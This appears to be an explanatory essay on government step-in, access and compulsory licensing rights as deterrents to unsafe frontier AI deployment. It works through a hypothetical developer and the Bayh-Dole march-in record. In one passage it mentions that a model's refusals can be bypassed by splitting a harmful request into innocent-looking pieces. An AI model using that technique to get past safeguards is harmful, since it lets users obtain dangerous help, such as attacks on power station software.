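# Government step-in and licensing rights over frontier AI models as deterrents to unsafe deployment

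## What are step-in, access and licensing rights over an AI model?

Step-in, access and licensing rights are legal powers that let a government intervene in a technology that a private company owns and runs. An access right lets officials inspect, test or use an AI model. A compulsory licence requires the company to let the government or other firms use the model, usually for payment. A step-in right goes furthest, allowing the government to restrict the model, suspend it or take over its operation when stated conditions hold. Governments already hold rights of this kind over patents, railways and privately financed public buildings. Such rights matter for AI safety because a company that expects the government to intervene may take more care before it releases a model, so the government may never need to use them.

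### Models, weights and deployment

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models of its time. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating such models, uses roughly this definition. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines the term slightly differently, as a highly capable model that *could* pose severe risks to public safety, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. The definition uses "could" because developers often cannot predict what a model will be able to do, and users keep finding new abilities after release.

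The developer owns a set of files containing the model weights, a very large collection of numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. *Certified Safe* put the cost of training the most capable models of 2024 at over a hundred million dollars. Running a finished model costs vastly less, as Anderljung and colleagues pointed out, so most of the value and most of the danger lie in the files.

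With a hosted model, users send requests over a network and the weights stay on computers that the developer controls. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights and run them. Between these, a company can give some users limited access to the weights, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes. The choice matters a good deal for any right to intervene, because a developer that hosts its model can refuse customers, watch for abuse and withdraw a release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer loses those controls when it releases a model openly. It calls open release one-directional, because a company can open a closed model later but nobody can reverse the release.

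Developers also use models extensively in their own work, before or without any public release. This is called internal deployment. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, treat a system as internally deployed, rather than in development, if it already performs tasks for the organisation that built it. The internal version can be quite different from the public one. Developers often use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and they may let an internal system change code or start training runs. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, observe that developers increasingly use highly capable models internally to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight.

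A power over "deployment" may cover a company's internal use of a model, depending on the wording. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), from the research organisation Apollo Research, found that "deploy" could in most cases be read more broadly than public release, and that some definitions expressly include internal use. Such a power also needs a means of enforcement. Kwon and Casper found no enforcement mechanism in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025, for a system that stays within the company, however capable it is.

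### Where the rights come from

These rights predate AI. Licensing rights come from patent law. Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, the US government has a march-in right, which lets it require the owner of a patent on an invention it helped fund to license others, for instance if the owner has not put the invention to practical use or if health and safety needs are unmet. Many countries' patent laws also provide for compulsory licences on inventions that received no public money. Step-in rights come from infrastructure contracts, where both lenders and public authorities hold them. The World Bank's *Lender Protections and Government Support in PPPs* describes the lenders' version as a right to take control of a project when the project company is not performing. HM Treasury's *Standardisation of PF2 Contracts* (2012), a draft British model contract for privately financed public facilities,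 let the authority step in if it reasonably believed there was a serious risk to health, safety or the environment, if it had a statutory duty to discharge, or in an emergency.

The British clause covers issues that any step-in right over a model would also raise. The authority first sends a written notice stating what action it wants to take, why, when it will start and how long it expects to need. The contractor must then give reasonable assistance, and its own obligations lapse to the extent that the authority has taken them over. If the contractor did nothing wrong, the authority pays the full fee as though the service had continued and bears its own costs. If the contractor's breach caused the problem, the authority deducts its costs from the fee. The authority never has a duty to step in. The Australian Department of Finance's *Step-in Rights*, a model clause for government purchasing,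 also imposes no such duty, and it adds a withdrawal notice by which the customer hands the work back.

These terms do not carry over easily to AI. Infrastructure step-in exists mainly to keep a service going, and the Australian Department of Finance suggests it for cases where the customer needs continuity and could get the same service from another supplier. A government facing an unsafe model would usually want the service to stop. HM Treasury also had in mind problems that the authority was better placed to solve than the contractor. That is plausible for a failing school boiler but much less so for a frontier model, which few people outside the developer know how to run. Switching off a hosted model takes less skill than running one, so this difficulty mostly affects a government's ability to take over a model rather than shut it down.

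### What each right would do to one developer

A hypothetical developer, Tarn, has finished a hosted model that is very good at finding flaws in power station software. Tarn has trained the model to refuse harmful requests, but its testers know that the refusals fail when a user splits a request into innocent-looking pieces. A rival will launch a similar product in a few weeks, so Tarn decides to release on Monday and repair the safeguards later.

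Suppose first that the government has only an access right. Officials ask for the model on Thursday, and by Saturday they have found the trick with the split requests. It is now much more likely that somebody outside Tarn knows about the danger. Tarn may still release the model on Monday, because an access right does not let the government block the release. The officials might also have missed the flaw, which is more likely the less access they get. Kwon and Casper compare California's SB 53, which requires confidential summaries of risk but not the underlying evaluation data, with the federal bill mentioned above, which would let regulators ask for code, data and weights. Tarn could easily leave the split requests out of a summary it wrote itself. Even full access has limits, since Anderljung and colleagues thought it nearly impossible to test a general-purpose model for every task it might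 do well.

Some access rights have little to do with safety. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) mentions in passing new US procurement standards that require irrevocable government use rights. An agency with such a right could run Tarn's model for its own work, but that would not strengthen the model's weak safeguards.

Suppose the government could instead impose a compulsory licence, requiring Tarn to license the model to competitors. Tarn expects to earn 500 million dollars in the first year as the only seller. Under the licence, it expects 200 million from its own customers and 80 million in fees, so the order would cost it 220 million. A board that foresaw a loss of that size might well decide not to rush. But the threat encourages care only if the order depends on careless conduct, because a licence that the government could impose on any successful model would reduce Tarn's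 profits however careful it had been.

The order also does not stop the model from being deployed. Several companies then offer it instead of one, and each needs safeguards that hold. A patent owner has already published how the invention works, so a patent licence mostly removes a legal barrier. Tarn's weights, however, are secret. To license the model fully, Tarn would have to hand over the files, and every extra holder is another place from which they can leak. A milder order could make Tarn sell hosted access to its competitors on fair terms. Tarn would then keep the files, but even more users would have access to a model with weak safeguards.

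A step-in right lets the government act on the danger directly. It could order Tarn to block requests about industrial software, or to serve only customers whose identity it has checked. It could suspend the model until its refusals are reliable. In the most extreme case, officials or a contractor could direct the model's operation themselves, although a takeover alone would leave the same safeguards in place. During a suspension, Tarn would lose all of its income from the model, and it would probably lose some customers permanently. All of this assumes that Tarn hosts the model. If Tarn had published the weights on Monday, an order on Tuesday would shut down Tarn's own service but leave every downloaded copy running.

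The order also has to cover the right activity. If it forbids only sales to the public, Tarn can keep using the model internally, perhaps with fewer safeguards than the public version had.

### The two senses of "licensing"

"Licensing" has two nearly opposite meanings in this field. A compulsory licence requires a developer to let others, such as competitors, use its model, while a deployment licence is permission the developer must get before it releases a model. Writers on AI policy usually mean a deployment licence. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* uses the word in this sense when it discusses a system for licensing the creation and spread of frontier models. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) likewise treats licensing as an approval requirement, which a government could impose before training, before the release of weights, or before customers'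 software can connect to a hosted model.

In Anderljung and colleagues' version, the developer gets a deployment licence by showing that it meets safety standards, and keeps the licence only while it continues to meet them. They thought a separate development licence might also be necessary, because thieves can steal a model before its release and companies use models internally. *Certified Safe* works out the idea in more detail, basing it on aircraft certification. Under its scheme, the regulator first authorises the training run. During training, the regulator sets requirements for deployment and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets them. After training, the developer runs the experiments, and the regulator permits deployment under stated conditions if the results meet the requirements.

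*Certified Safe* retells a drug scandal that shows why the timing matters. In 1937 the American firm S.E. Massengill shipped 633 crates of a liquid medicine that contained a poison used as antifreeze and had never been tested for toxicity. The Food and Drug Administration sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to recover the stock, and more than a hundred people died. In 1938 Congress required firms to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The recovery effort resembles a step-in after release, and the 1938 rule is a precursor of a deployment licence. Published model weights, however, could not be collected the way inspectors collected bottles.

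For Tarn, a deployment licence and a step-in right differ mainly in what happens if the government does nothing. Under a licence, Monday's release is unlawful until the regulator approves it, whereas under a step-in right it goes ahead unless the government acts in time. The licence therefore looks safer, but Anderljung and colleagues warned that licensing could excessively burden the developers of the models of 2023, and they wanted it only for the highest-risk activities. A licence also has to be enforced. *Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned deployment, including internal deployment, first among the problems with its own scheme. A regulator that catches an unlicensed model in operation needs some power to stop it, and that power would be very like a step-in right.

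### A right that stays unused

When the government suspends a model that people rely on, customers lose a service, the company loses income, and officials have to answer for both. The hope behind a step-in right is that Tarn's directors will consider the threat of suspension before Monday. If they expect a suspension within days, an early release earns very little, and repairing the safeguards first becomes the better business decision. Preventing an act by threatening a consequence for it is called deterrence. It needs both credibility, the degree to which Tarn believes the government would carry out the threat, and assurance, Tarn's confidence that the government will leave it alone if it complies. An access right helps with credibility, because officials who have seen the flaw can threaten to act on it.

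It would be hard to tell from outside whether such a power was working as a deterrent. US agencies left the march-in right unused for decades, which is equally consistent with patent owners behaving well for fear of it and with their never thinking about it. The June 2026 order against Fable 5, a model from the American developer Anthropic, is mainly evidence about a power in use. It is harder to establish whether a government can change what a company like Tarn does by holding such a power over a frontier model without using it.

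## When does a threat to intervene change what a developer does?

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished a state's brute force, which succeeds when used, from its power to hurt, which succeeds best when held in reserve. A successful threat, he wrote, is one that nobody has to carry out. Whether a threat to suspend a model succeeds depends on a comparison the developer makes before release and another the government makes afterwards.

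### The developer's comparison

Economists usually analyze a decision to break a rule as Gary Becker (1974) analyzed theft and tax evasion in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968. He assumed that people break a rule when they expect to do better by breaking it than by doing something else. An offender who gains Y and faces a punishment worth f with probability p has an expected utility of p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y), where U measures how much the offender values a sum of money. A risk-neutral offender considers a certain loss of $1m and a 10% chance of losing $10m equally bad. For such an offender, the expression reduces to Y − p × f, and the offender expects to gain from breaking the rule if this figure is positive.

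A developer with a dangerous model loses money only if two things happen: somebody detects the danger, and the government then acts. Let p be the chance of detection, q the chance that the government acts once it knows, L the developer's loss if it does, and G what the developer gains by deploying now instead of after repairs. The developer holds back if

p × q × L > G

Suppose that releasing on Monday is worth $400m more to Tarn, the hypothetical developer with the weak safeguards, than releasing after repairs. Suppose also that a suspension would cost Tarn $1.5bn, including the loss of customers who never come back, and that officials have an even chance of finding the flaw. If the board thinks the government would act on such a finding with a probability of 0.4, the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.4 × $1.5bn, or $300m, and Tarn releases. At 0.6, the expected loss is $450m, and Tarn repairs the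 safeguards first. The decision changes at a probability of about 0.53, so a fairly small change in the board's estimate can reverse it.

Detection matters just as much. With q still at 0.4, raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 brings the expected loss to $480m, which is enough to deter Tarn. If p is below about 0.27, Tarn releases the model even if the government is certain to act on whatever it finds. An access right strengthens the threat by making detection more likely.

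Few boards are exactly risk-neutral. Becker cited the common view among judges that offenders respond more to the likelihood of punishment than to its severity, and he showed that, in his framework, this means offenders like risk. Data on seven serious crimes in American states also supported the judges' view. An established company that fears ruin may instead be risk-averse, in which case a small chance of a huge loss deters it more than the expected loss alone would. A start-up with a few months' cash left is harder to deter, because it cannot lose more than it is worth.

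A developer may also suffer part of the loss without any government order. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) models developers who can save money by making an unsafe product, users who lose by adopting one, and commentators who warn users with varying accuracy. If exposure alone would cost Tarn $300m in lost customers, the expected loss at q = 0.4 rises by $150m, to $450m, and Tarn waits. Reputation can also matter to managers beyond its effect on sales. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) describe interviews with executives whose companies had been through scandals. Serious damage to profits was not widespread, but the executives still cared deeply about the bad publicity.

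### The government's comparison

The developer's estimate of q should depend on what the government will want to do when the moment comes. Let H be the harm that the government expects if the model stays in use, s the share of that harm that an order can still prevent, and C the cost of acting, which includes lawsuits, political trouble and the services that users lose. A government that considers only the case in front of it acts if

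s × H > C

Suppose the flaw in Tarn's model threatens $5bn of damage, and the government could prevent all of it by issuing an order, at a cost of $2bn. Acting would leave the government $3bn better off.

We can predict what Tarn will do by working backwards from the last decision. On Tuesday, with the model released and the flaw known, the government compares $5bn with $2bn and suspends the model. Tarn's board can make the same comparison on Sunday. It therefore sets q at 1, expects to lose 0.5 × $1.5bn, or $750m, and decides to repair the safeguards before releasing the model, so the government never has to issue the order.

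Now suppose that Tarn's customers, including power companies, would switch to the new model within hours and could not easily switch back, so that intervening on Tuesday would cost $6bn. That is more than the $5bn of harm it would prevent, so the government would look for a reason not to act. The board can foresee this on Sunday, whatever ministers promised on Friday, so it sets q at zero and releases the model. A larger L would not help, because it would still be multiplied by zero. A low s, for instance because others already have copies of the model, has the same effect as a high C.

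The threat fails here even if the ministers meant it. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling observed that governments sometimes bluff and sometimes make sincere threats but then change their minds. A developer that foresees the change of mind can treat a sincere threat as a bluff.

Tarn does not know C. If it thinks there is a 60% chance that acting would cost $2bn and a 40% chance that it would cost $6bn, then q is 0.6 and Tarn holds back. If those odds were reversed, it would release. Tarn can also raise C by signing up customers who would suffer from a suspension. Schelling used the legal idea of the "last clear chance" to describe this kind of manoeuvre. When both sides want to avoid a collision, the side that leaves the other with the last chance to turn aside often has the advantage. A developer whose model already runs in a thousand control rooms has left that chance to the government.

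A threat can be believable even if carrying it out would hurt the government more than the developer. *Credible Commitments*, a set of lecture notes on strategic threats, makes this point. In the example, suspension costs the government $2bn and Tarn only $1.5bn, but the threat works because the government would otherwise suffer $5bn of harm.

### How a government can make the threat believable

If intervening would do more harm than good, the government needs a way to change its own later choice. *Credible Commitments* lists three ways: changing the future payoffs, reducing one's own freedom of action, and manipulating risk.

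The government's reputation also affects whether intervention is worthwhile, because backing down over Tarn would lead other developers to expect it to back down with them. If suspending Tarn's model would prevent another $1.5bn of later harm by making other developers more careful, the total benefit would be $6.5bn, and suspension would be worthwhile even at a cost of $6bn. The reputational benefit is larger if the government expects many similar cases and other developers are watching.

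An agency's reputation can also exceed its powers. Ayres and Braithwaite recount Hawkins's study of British water pollution inspectors, whose fines were trivial. The inspectors talked up the humiliation of a court appearance and tried to give the impression that polluters would have to comply in the end. In 1987, by contrast, the chairman of the Australian Broadcasting Tribunal publicly called his own agency a "toothless tiger" because of gaps in one area of its law, although it had strong powers elsewhere. Ayres and Braithwaite also warn that an agency with a great power it rarely uses can lose its reputation if its first attempt to use that power fails. This gives officials a motive to avoid using it, which a well-advised developer may notice.

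Schelling called reducing one's own freedom of action burning bridges. An enemy keeps advancing on an army that can retreat, because the army may do so, but if the army burns the bridge behind it, the enemy knows that advancing means a fight. A law that required suspension whenever a model failed a stated test would work in the same way. It would set q at 1 after detection, whatever the government wanted by then. The drawback is that if deterrence failed or the test gave a false alarm, the government would have to spend its $6bn to save $5bn or less. Schelling argued that such a rule can still be worthwhile if the other side understands it and controls its own actions. He also saw that it is hard to make the rule credible, since people expect a responsible government to reconsider and find a way to give "one more chance".

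Schelling suggested that a government whose rules have unclear limits may gain from a reputation for occasionally overreacting, because developers then have less reason to look for gaps. This technique is dangerous for a regulator because developers that have done nothing wrong also hear about the overreactions.

### Small steps up to a large one

A government can also choose a measure that officials would be more willing to use. Becker noticed that very high punishments can weaken deterrence by making judges and juries unwilling to convict. Suppose Parliament doubled Tarn's loss from intervention to $3bn by allowing only permanent closure, and officials became so reluctant to intervene that q fell from 0.6 to 0.2. Tarn's expected loss would fall from $450m to $300m, and it would release the model.

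Ayres and Braithwaite found the same difficulty in agencies whose only effective power was to withdraw a licence. Taking a television station off the air is so drastic that an agency can rarely justify it, and the broadcaster knows this. They proposed an enforcement pyramid, in which officials start with persuasion and escalate to a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, temporary suspension of the licence and finally its permanent loss. Officials escalate only while the company refuses to comply, and ease off once it complies. The pyramid is based on tit-for-tat, a strategy from game theory that John Scholz had applied to regulation. The regulator cooperates until the company cheats, then retaliates, and forgives as soon as the company cooperates again.

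The low steps deter little by themselves. Suppose the government splits Tarn's $1.5bn loss into a ban on industrial requests that costs $300m, a fine of $500m and a suspension that costs $700m. Even if the ban is certain once officials find the flaw, its expected cost is only $150m, far below Tarn's $400m gain. Tarn waits only if it expects the government to move on to the higher steps. Small steps help because each is easy to justify, and each refusal makes the next one easier to justify. They also remove the profit from stalling. Langbein and Kerwin, whose model Ayres and Braithwaite discuss, showed that a company facing a single negotiable penalty often gains by delaying, because delay postpones its costs and may win concessions.

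Gradual offences also call for gradual responses. Schelling described a child who, told to stay out of the water, dips its feet in from the bank, then stands up, then wades, without ever obviously breaking the rule. A developer could likewise release a model to fifty testers, then to selected customers, then to all of them. A government that can only suspend will seldom find a stage at which suspension looks proportionate, but one with smaller measures can respond at each stage. The pyramid's weakness is that escalation takes time. Ayres and Braithwaite developed it largely from work on nursing homes, mines and drug companies, where an inspector can usually return in a month. If a flaw could let an attacker shut down a power station within hours, the government needs to be able to start near the top of the pyramid.

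The evidence for the pyramid is weaker than the argument for it. A survey of 96 Australian agencies found a group with enormous powers that the agencies almost never used, which Ayres and Braithwaite call "benign big guns". The Reserve Bank, for example, could take over banks. But the data were not enough to show whether these agencies achieved their goals. *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* later rejected the idea as a general theory, citing evidence that nonviolent resistance movements succeed about twice as often as armed ones. That is a good reason not to extend the theory to every kind of force, but it has little bearing on suspending a commercial licence.

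### Leaving compliant developers alone

Schelling argued that a threat to shoot someone who takes another step must come with an assurance not to shoot if they stop, because otherwise they have no reason to stop.

To include this in the developer's condition, let r be the chance that the government intervenes against Tarn even though Tarn has repaired its safeguards. Waiting now carries an expected loss of r × L, so Tarn holds back only if (p × q − r) × L > G. With p at 0.5 and q at 0.6, the expected loss from releasing early was $450m, which was enough to deter Tarn. If r is 0.1, waiting costs Tarn $150m in expectation, and the difference falls to $300m, which no longer exceeds G. A one-in-ten chance of arbitrary intervention is therefore enough to make Tarn release early, even though the government is just as likely as before to punish a careless release.

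A threat to intervene can even hasten unsafe deployment if the developer expects the government to intervene however the developer behaves. Schelling argued that an enemy who expects a surprise attack anyway has more reason to strike first. Similarly, a developer that expects to lose control of its model regardless may prefer to sell as much as it can beforehand.

Ayres and Braithwaite add a psychological reason for restraint. They imagine a taxpayer who fills in his return honestly because he thinks that is right, but makes a mistake. He apologises and pays if the auditor assumes an honest error, but if the auditor treats him as a cheat, he stops trying to understand the law and starts trying to beat the auditor. They expect companies to behave similarly, and point to industries where heavy punishment produced organised resistance.

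Assurance is harder to give when the government wants a developer to do something new. Schelling called such a threat compellence, as opposed to deterrence. "Do not release this model until the safeguards hold" is a deterrent demand. The government can wait indefinitely, the developer has to make the first move, and every month without an intervention confirms that compliance works. "Withdraw the model you released last week" and "give our officials access to it" are compellent demands. The government now has to move first and set a deadline that is long enough for the developer to comply but short enough that it has to. The demand may also be vague about how much is enough, and a developer that complies has to wonder whether another demand will follow.

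Compellence often means applying pressure until the other side gives in, so the government must be able to sustain it for that long. If suspending Tarn's service costs the public $100m a week and Tarn can hold out for six months, the public loses about $2.6bn before Tarn gives in. It is therefore cheaper for the government to use the same power as a threat before release than to apply pressure afterwards.

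### Restraint that forestalls an order

So far Tarn has had two choices, to release or to wait. Glazer and McMillan (1992), in *Pricing by the Firm Under Regulatory Threat*, studied a monopolist that can choose from a range of prices, knowing that legislators may decide to regulate it. Each legislator compares the public's gain from regulation with the effort of drafting and promoting a bill. A higher price makes the gain larger and a bill more likely. The threat alone therefore always leads the monopolist to charge less than it otherwise would.

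In Tarn's case, q depends on how careful Tarn is. Suppose a full repair would cost it $400m in delay, while a quick partial repair would cost $150m and cut expected harm from $5bn to $1.9bn. With s at 1 and C at $2bn, the government would then lose by acting, so Tarn makes the partial repair and releases the model. The threat has reduced expected harm by $3.1bn without being used, but $1.9bn remains.

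A company that understands the government's position will tend to stop reducing risk at about the point where intervention is no longer worthwhile. The cost of intervening therefore determines how much danger remains, which is another argument for small measures. If the government could restrict the model at a cost of $200m instead of suspending it at a cost of $2bn, Tarn would have to reduce the expected harm much further to avoid an order, provided the restriction would cost Tarn enough to matter.

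A model's danger is harder to see than a monopolist's price, however, so Tarn might find it cheaper to lower p, the chance of detection. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that AI companies respond to regulation strategically, by reducing their formal exposure, moving activities across organisational or national boundaries, or passing risk to the firms that use their products. If Tarn could cut p from 0.5 to 0.3 by moving the riskiest uses to a less visible subsidiary, the expected loss at q = 0.6 would be $270m, and it would go ahead. A threat strong enough to frighten a developer may therefore lead it to hide risks instead of reducing them.

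### How rivals change the sum

Competition weakens the threat mainly by raising G. If the first company to launch will win most of the market, releasing on Monday might be worth $600m to Tarn instead of $400m, and an expected loss of $450m would no longer deter it.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a stylised race in which unsafe development earns more whatever the rival does. In each round, a company develops safely or unsafely. Against a safe rival, safe development earns 1.0 and unsafe development 2.4. Against an unsafe rival, the figures are 0.6 and 2.0. Unsafe development therefore earns 1.4 more in either case, and it moves the company forward 1.5 times as fast. The only downside for the company is a private risk that builds up over the race. To make safe development the more profitable choice within a single round, a regulator would have to add an expected penalty of more than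 1.4. The researchers chose these payoffs for their experiment, so they illustrate how a race can make a threat ineffective but don't measure the pressure on real developers.

In other models, firms show more restraint. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two profit-seeking firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, and a disaster would end their profits. When their capabilities are equal, both firms pause if they are not too far above the safety threshold, and race if they are further above it. They pause without any government involvement, partly because each knows that breaking the pause would set off a race. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticises existing models for concentrating on winner-takes-all contests, since several AI products may well share a market.

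A government can lower G by applying the same rule to everyone. Suppose half of Tarn's $400m comes from reaching customers before its rival. If the rival also has to repair its safeguards before launching, G falls to $200m, and even the weaker threat, with an expected loss of $300m, is enough to deter Tarn. But the rule has to cover all serious competitors, and a power over domestic companies would not cover a foreign one that is equally close to launching.

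### Developers who do not fit the arithmetic

Some developers will hold back a model even when they would expect to gain from releasing it. Ayres and Braithwaite describe nursing home managers who made expensive improvements despite facing almost no legal risk, because the law required it or because they agreed that residents would benefit. They also quote an estimate by Chester Bowles, from his work at the US Office of Price Administration during the Second World War, that 20% of firms would obey any rule unconditionally, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would probably comply as long as the threat to the dishonest 5% was credible. These figures concern wartime price controls and are not a forecast for a handful of AI companies, but they suggest that a threat can support honest developers by assuring them that careless rivals will not get away with unsafe releases.

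Misjudgement is a more serious problem for deterrence. Tarn's testers knew about the flaw, but a developer that sincerely believes its safeguards are sound will expect officials to find nothing. If the true chance of detection is 0.5 but the board puts it at 0.2, the board will estimate the expected loss at $180m when q = 0.6, and the company will release in good faith. Schelling remarked that a threat cannot work on someone who does not hear it, does not understand it or cannot control himself. Raising the penalty may encourage such a developer to test more carefully, or less carefully if the law punishes only dangers that the company knew about, because ignorance is then a defence. Letting officials examine the model before release and tell the board what they found is likely to do more good than a larger fine.

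A few companies may refuse to give way whatever the penalty. Some of the inspectors in Ayres and Braithwaite's research recalled nursing home owners who let the state close them down because they resented being told what to do. Ayres and Braithwaite argued that the law needs sanctions for such cases that remove the ability to do harm, since a fine only makes harm expensive. Unlike a fine, a step-in right lets the government stop a hosted model if the threat fails.

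Finally, a developer may expect a rescue. If Tarn believes that the government would cover 60% of its losses after a suspension, because the country depends on its other products, its own loss falls from $1.5bn to $600m. At p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, the expected loss is then $180m, and the threat no longer deters. Compensation for a blameless developer does not weaken the threat, and it makes waiting safer by reducing the damage from a mistaken order. Support becomes a problem when a careless developer can count on it too. A government that regards a company as too important to fail will find it hard to convince the company's board that it would not step in with support.

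## Have unused intervention rights worked in other industries?

Governments have long held rights to license other companies' drug patents and to take over failing banks, so there is a record for checking whether unused rights deter. A threat to use these rights may lead the owner to cut a product's price or hurry it to market to avoid losing control of it, whereas a licence actually imposed mostly affects other firms, which can now make the product. Studies of imposed licences therefore show what intervention costs and who gains from it, but they reveal little about deterrence.

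### March-in rights since 1980

Under the march-in right in 35 U.S.C. 203, a section of the Bayh-Dole Act, the agency that funded an invention can require its owner to grant further licences on any of four grounds. The first is that the owner has not taken effective steps towards practical use, or is unlikely to take them within a reasonable time. The second is that the owner and its licensees do not reasonably satisfy a health or safety need. The third is that they do not meet a federal regulation on public use. The fourth is that an exclusive licensee has broken, or never made, the required agreement to manufacture in the United States. If the owner refuses to grant the licence, the agency can do so itself.

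The procedure is slow. Center Forward's *Bayh-Dole March-In Rights* explains that the owner can appeal to the US Court of Federal Claims. If the agency acts on the first or third ground, the statute suspends its decision until the appeals are over.

Anyone can petition an agency to march in. GAO's *Intellectual Property* (2026) counts about a dozen petitions since 1980, all of which the agencies turned down.

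An early petition came from CellPro, which sold a device for separating stem cells. In 1997 it asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to march in on patents held by Johns Hopkins University. Morrison Foerster's *Biden Administration Proposes Novel Use of Price as Justification for Agency Exercise* reports that CellPro argued patients might otherwise lose an essential technology. NIH refused. KEI, a campaign group that favours march-in, blames the refusal for CellPro's bankruptcy and the loss of a device that some cancer doctors preferred, in *Bayh-Dole cases involving royalty free or march-in rights*. KEI also says the case had one benefit, because NIH did not let Johns Hopkins enforce an injunction against CellPro's device until regulators had approved the competing one. If KEI is right, the petition temporarily preserved patients' access to the device, as a licence would have done.

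Later petitions were mostly about price. In late 2003, Abbott raised the US price of its HIV drug Norvir about fivefold, and a consumer group and several members of Congress asked NIH to act. NIH declined because, according to the Congressional Research Service's *March-In Rights Under the Bayh-Dole Act*, it holds that price alone does not justify march-in as long as the invention is on the market and patients can get it.

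The prostate cancer drug Xtandi was a harder test of that position. It could cost an uninsured patient as much as $178,000 a year, and three of its patents came from federally funded research at the University of California. One person GAO interviewed said it cost between $30,000 and $57,000 in other rich countries. Between 2016 and 2021, petitioners asked the health and defence departments several times to march in, and both refused. The health department wrote in March 2023 that it refused because the drug was widely available and march-in would be a poor way to lower its price, since the proceedings were long and the patents did not have many years left.

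The second reason weakens the threat more than the first does. When officials say their own procedure takes too long to be useful, they show every other patent owner that there is little to fear from it.

### The attempt to add price, and the letter to Harvard

The dispute over price is about the definition of "practical application", which an owner achieves only if the invention's benefits are available to the public "on reasonable terms". Campaigners argue that a very high price is not reasonable. Their opponents reply that Congress never meant the act to control prices and that offering the product for sale is enough. The Congressional Research Service's *Pricing and March-In Rights Under the Bayh-Dole Act* sets out both arguments.

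In December 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the regulations under the act, published draft guidance that partly sided with the campaigners. Agencies could consider price under both the practical-use ground and the health or safety ground, but NIST did not define an unreasonable price. Only two of its eight worked examples discussed price, one about water purification and the other about respiratory masks, both during a public health emergency. None of the three examples about drug development discussed price.

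The draft drew 51,762 comments, and about 91% of them supported it. All 52 comments from universities opposed it, most of them arguing that companies would stop licensing university inventions if an agency might later object to the price. This is the problem of assurance from the developer's side, since an investor who cannot tell which price is safe may not invest at all. GAO found that even the agencies that helped write the draft disagreed about including price, and by December 2025 NIST had no date for finishing it.

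In August 2025 the Trump administration threatened to use the Bayh-Dole Act against Harvard University. According to The Standard's *Harvard patents targeted by Trump administration*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the university that his department had begun a march-in process and might license Harvard's patents or take ownership of them. *March-In Rights Revisited*, from the law firm Quarles, lists three alleged failures by Harvard: to disclose inventions and claim title to them on time, to give preference to American industry, and to bring inventions into practical use. *From Technology Transfer to Takings Clause*, from the law firm MBHB, explains that the march-in section allows only licences. Taking title depends on a different section, 35 U.S.C. 202, and on missed deadlines.

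The letter made the power more believable than it had been for decades, because an official had finally said he was using it. It did less to assure other universities that filing their paperwork on time would protect them, since the administration was already fighting Harvard over research funding and university policy. Jones Day's *Unintended Consequences* (2026) advised patent owners that the administration seemed willing to use the threat of march-in as leverage over recipients of federal money. A university may conclude from this that it should avoid quarrels with the government, a lesson unrelated to getting inventions to the public.

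GAO still recorded no completed march-in in February 2026, six months after the letter, and there is no sign of one since.

### Success or an empty threat?

Several people told GAO that the right is valuable even when unused because it gives leverage. Non-use alone cannot show whether they are correct, so it helps to consider which owners had anything to lose from its use.

A march-in order alone could have brought in cheap copies of at most a few drugs. Of 883 new drugs approved between 1985 and 2022, 68 had at least one patent that disclosed federal funding, according to an academic study that GAO reviewed. Only 18, or 2% of the total, had no other patents. An agency can march in only on patents that it helped to fund, so if a drug has five patents and the government paid for one, a rival with a licence on that one still cannot sell a copy.

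The few exposed owners also knew how NIH had answered the petitions. A company that kept its drug on sale could expect NIH not to issue an order, whatever the price, so the threat put almost no pressure on prices.

The case is less clear for the act's original purpose, which was to stop owners from leaving inventions unused. Some companies may have hurried a product along for fear of losing exclusivity. However, a company that has paid for rights to a promising drug usually wants to sell it anyway, so the threat encourages what profit already encourages. Isolating the threat's effect would require comparing similar inventions with and without federal money to see whether the funded ones reached the market sooner. GAO could describe only hypothetical effects of exercising the right, since nobody had ever exercised it.

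University licences, by contrast, normally set deadlines for development and sale, and the university can terminate the licence of a company that misses them. One official told GAO that the university rarely has to step in or even send a reminder. When a company does miss a deadline, the university takes the invention back and licenses it to another firm if it can find a suitable one. The right is seldom used but probably effective, because licensees know that universities do use it. It also costs the university little to enforce, and both sides can check whether the deadlines have been met.

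### Bargaining over Cipro and HIV drugs

Governments that buy medicines have threatened patent owners more directly. After letters containing anthrax spores were sent to American news organisations and senators in September and October 2001, the US government wanted a large stock of Cipro, an antibiotic patented by Bayer. Generic manufacturers offered to make the drug for much less, and Senator Charles Schumer urged the government to buy from them under a statute that lets it use a patent and pay the owner afterwards. Tommy Thompson, the health secretary, resisted at first, but then said publicly that he would look elsewhere if Bayer did not lower its price. Within days Bayer agreed to sell 100 million tablets at 95 cents each, down from about $1.77.

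Several things strengthened the threat. Other firms could make the drug, the demand was simply for a lower price, and the public was frightened enough to accept an unusual step. Canada had just ordered a generic version, although it soon came to terms with Bayer. But the US was defending drug patents in trade talks at the time, and overriding one at home would have embarrassed its negotiators. It is hard to say how much of the 46% price cut came from the threat, because an order for 100 million tablets would have earned a discount anyway and other antibiotics also worked against anthrax.

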